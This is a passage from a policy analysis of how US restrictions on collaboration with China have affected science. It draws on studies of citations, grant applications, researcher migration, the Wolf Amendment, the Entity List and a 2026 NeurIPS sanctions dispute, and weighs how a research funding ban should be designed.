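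| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China who worked a lot with Americans but not Europeans | Researchers in China who worked a lot with Europeans but not Americans | Before and after 2018 | 6% fewer citations and about 9% fewer papers in top journals |

### Losses in the United States

Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the American papers got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite them. Their interviews with 12 scientists suggest that at least some of the harm was real. Several had lost access to laboratories and machines in China that they needed. The NIH had suspended two scientists' funding for years, and one of them all but closed the lab. In the data, scientists also did not make up for the lost Chinese collaborations by working more with other countries.

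The pandemic also disrupted work with China, which makes these results harder to interpret. But the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH funding, so the investigations probably explain some of it. The study covered medicine and the life sciences, and the losses in AI could be quite different.

In the study by Li and colleagues, scientists who moved to new topics generally lost less federal money. Changing topics did not protect those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, those of Asian descent or those early in their careers. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of those without.

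Agencies may have rejected more of these scientists' proposals, or the scientists may have applied less often. Xie and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in a survey conducted from December 2021 to March 2022, which the Asian American Scholar Forum later cited against the SAFE Research Act. Of the respondents who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they now wanted to avoid applying for them. Among all respondents who planned to avoid applying, 84 percent said they feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms. Xie and colleagues warn that people who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, which would exaggerate the fear.

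Some scientists left the United States. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to track Chinese-origin scientists who moved back to China. By 2018 junior researchers were returning at four to five times the 2005–2010 rate, rising to five to six times by 2021 in most fields. Stanford SCCEI, a research centre that summarised the final paper, reports that departures from the United States rose 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. Departures were already rising before 2018, so the Initiative cannot explain the whole increase, and most Chinese-born scientists have stayed.

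A funding ban could strengthen the laboratories it was meant to slow if it led even a few senior researchers to leave for China. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a plan in 2019 to return to China and later became dean of Peking University's AI institute. Someone in that position can pass on much more unpublished know-how than an American co-author who exchanges drafts by email.

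### Losses in China

Aghion and colleagues provide the best evidence that losing American partners hurts Chinese researchers. Those who had worked closely with Americans found new co-authors, but these had weaker publication records. The damage was greatest for the most productive researchers, those in fields that Americans dominated, and those whose American co-authors had played a leading part in the joint papers.

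Aghion and colleagues also roughly estimate that, without the American restrictions, researchers across China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. They put the loss in total publications at only about 4 percent. Chinese science kept growing at much the same pace, and they call the overall effect "relatively modest".

A loss of 12,000 top papers in a year would still be a large effect, but the estimate is uncertain. It assumes that results for one group of researchers apply to many others, and Aghion and colleagues note that another study with a similar design found a much smaller effect on each researcher. Their comparison also includes all the restrictions the Trump administration introduced in 2018, so it cannot separate the effect of the China Initiative from that of the NIH investigations.

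These findings support the view that American partners supply something Chinese scientists cannot quickly replace. Aghion and colleagues found that the average loss for an affected Chinese researcher was about as large as the loss Jia and colleagues found for an American life scientist. More Chinese researchers were exposed, since 146,000 of them worked with Americans in 2018, compared with 99,000 Americans who worked with Chinese colleagues. A government that cares most about its lead over China might accept losses on both sides, but one that wants more medical discoveries would not.

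The results apply only partly to a funding ban. A ban on listed partners would end joint projects outright, which the investigations often didn't, so each affected project might lose more. But scientists could check the lists and would have less reason to fear arrest for an old connection. The NSF's planned certifications might bring back some of the fear, since many survey respondents worried about making mistakes on forms.

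### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment has restricted NASA's bilateral work with China since 2011, and Congress renews it every year in a spending law. *Bad Idea*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it a significant hindrance to civil space projects between the two countries. Hart (2025) says in *Argument That the Wolf Amendment Should Be Repealed* that it has almost entirely removed space diplomacy from American policy towards China.

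Nobody appears to have measured Chinese or American space research before and after the Wolf Amendment, so most of the debate relies on examples. In 2024 China's Chang'e-6 probe brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. *Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats* (Hu and Tang, 2024), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, treats the mission as evidence that the restriction failed. The mission shows that China could achieve a first in space without NASA's help, but China might have done it sooner with NASA.

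Critics, including The Space Review, also argue that the amendment gave China more reason to develop its own technology and find other partners. The Space Review adds that the amendment discourages even the cooperation it permits. Both effects are plausible, but China wanted an independent space programme long before 2011.

The harm to American scientists is easier to see. China invited researchers from every country to apply for the Chang'e-6 samples, but Americans who relied on NASA faced legal obstacles. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* says staff may use publicly available Chinese data, work with Chinese scientists in multinational teams and, under certain conditions, write joint papers. Hu and Tang therefore go too far when they describe cooperation with China as illegal. In 2025 China's space agency included Brown University and Stony Brook University among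 the foreign borrowers of samples from an earlier mission, Chang'e-5.

Space is an imperfect guide to AI because other American laws already kept rocket and satellite technology from China, while AI researchers there can download much of what American academics produce.

### Universities on the Entity List

The effect of putting a Chinese university on the Entity List is even less certain. No published study seems to separate it from the effects of the investigations, the pandemic and visa restrictions. A useful study would compare listed universities with similar unlisted ones, before and after the Commerce Department acted.

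Export controls can cut off a lab's access to American tools. After the Commerce Department added the Harbin Institute of Technology to its Entity List in 2020, people there lost access to MATLAB, a widely used American engineering program. But the list still allows joint papers, such as the 22 federally funded ones with a laboratory in China's nuclear weapons complex. A funding ban would close this gap, so it may have more effect than the Entity List's record suggests.

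### Joint research since 2019

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, a report from the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that joint research by US and Chinese scientists on critical technologies has declined since peaking in 2019. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI research peaked the same year, according to The Wire China. ASPI concludes that security policies are having an effect. The timing is consistent with that, but the pandemic began soon after the peak, and visa rules also kept scientists apart.

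ASPI found that the United States was still China's largest research partner. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that there were now "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, but that may be true only of Ren's own circle.

In Chinese science as a whole, papers with foreign co-authors increased between 2018 and 2025, but papers without them increased faster. According to Wagner, China's total output rose from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million over that period. The number with a foreign co-author rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, while their share fell from 23 to 18 percent.

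Wagner also found that the foreign share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, materials science and other fields with possible military uses, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If security rules had driven the decline, one would expect larger drops in the fields with possible military uses. But the data combine all foreign countries, so Americans could have left computer science projects while Europeans took their place.

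Wagner found that security-related words became rarer after 2018 in computer science papers by Chinese authors, but more common in the field overall. The analysis is preliminary and covers about 9,000 papers with Chinese authors. These authors may have changed what they study or just how they describe it. If they changed only the description, a grant officer who searched abstracts for military terms would miss some of the riskiest projects.

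### AI safety research

Americans do most of their AI safety research without foreign co-authors, according to Bucknall and colleagues, so a ban would probably affect only a small part of it. But China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, and some of their joint work is on AI safety. None of the studies of the 2018 restrictions measured their effect on AI safety research.

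The number of papers lost may be a poor measure of the harm a ban would do. An American lab can replace a Chinese co-author on a general study of chatbot behaviour, but not so easily on a verification device that both governments have to trust. Preventing a handful of projects like the second could harm AI safety more than losing many ordinary papers.

### The NeurIPS dispute

A dispute in 2026 showed how quickly Chinese institutions can respond with restrictions of their own. On 23 March, NeurIPS published a handbook saying it would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that included Chinese companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were also affected, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

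Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior Chinese researchers resigned from conference roles and that the China Computer Federation urged its members to stay away unless the rule changed. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential official body, stopped funding travel to the event. It also accused the organisers of distorting academic fairness, according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

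NeurIPS dropped the rule after four days. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said the database covered far more organisations than the law required the conference to exclude, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. As of April, the Chinese association still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference towards a scientist's record. One Chinese scientist, a former area chair at NeurIPS, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers for fear of harming their careers.

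Chinese scientists don't always follow such signals. The China Computer Federation had also lowered its rating of IJCAI, another large AI conference, but Chinese authors still submitted the most papers there in 2026, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems kept many of them from attending.

A deliberate funding ban would last longer than four days and might provoke a stronger reaction. Chinese science bodies have already asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make the events more competitive. If more of the best Chinese work moved there, Americans would find it harder to follow. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that it had also become very hard to attract applicants from Tsinghua and Peking Universities.

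### Slowing a lab and refusing to take part

Evidence about Chinese output matters only if a ban is meant to slow a laboratory down. A ban can also keep American scientists and public money out of Chinese weapons and police work, even if the Chinese project finishes on time.

For example, MERICS describes a 2021 paper on a proposed neural network to help surveillance cameras detect "abnormalities" in people's behaviour. A researcher at the University of Huddersfield in England wrote it with colleagues at the Xi'an University of Posts and Telecommunications, which runs joint laboratories with the Ministry of Public Security. If the British researcher had declined, the Chinese team might have found another partner or finished alone. The refusal would then not have helped the people under surveillance, but Huddersfield would not have contributed to the technology.

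The Wolf Amendment requires officials to certify, before NASA works directly with a Chinese organisation, that the contact carries no security risk and involves nobody with a direct role in human rights abuses, according to New Space Economy. China's success on the Moon is evidence that the amendment is not an effective way to slow the country's space programme, but it has no bearing on whether NASA should work with people responsible for abuses.

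The two aims also call for different targets. A ban meant to slow a laboratory should focus on fields where Americans lead and the partner would be hard to replace, because Aghion and colleagues found the largest losses there. It would work better if European governments joined. Computer vision is a poor target by this measure, since MERICS considers China a leader in it.

Someone who wants no part in repression could still put computer vision near the top of a list of research not to fund, because police use it to track people. They would have little reason to include cancer research or work on AI incident reports.

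A narrow ban would also do less harm to other research. Jia and colleagues found losses at most of the universities they examined and in fields with no obvious connection to national security. A ban limited to a few police and weapons laboratories would give most scientists less reason to abandon harmless work. But it would have to cover the right laboratories, including less obvious ones such as the police laboratories at the university in Xi'an.
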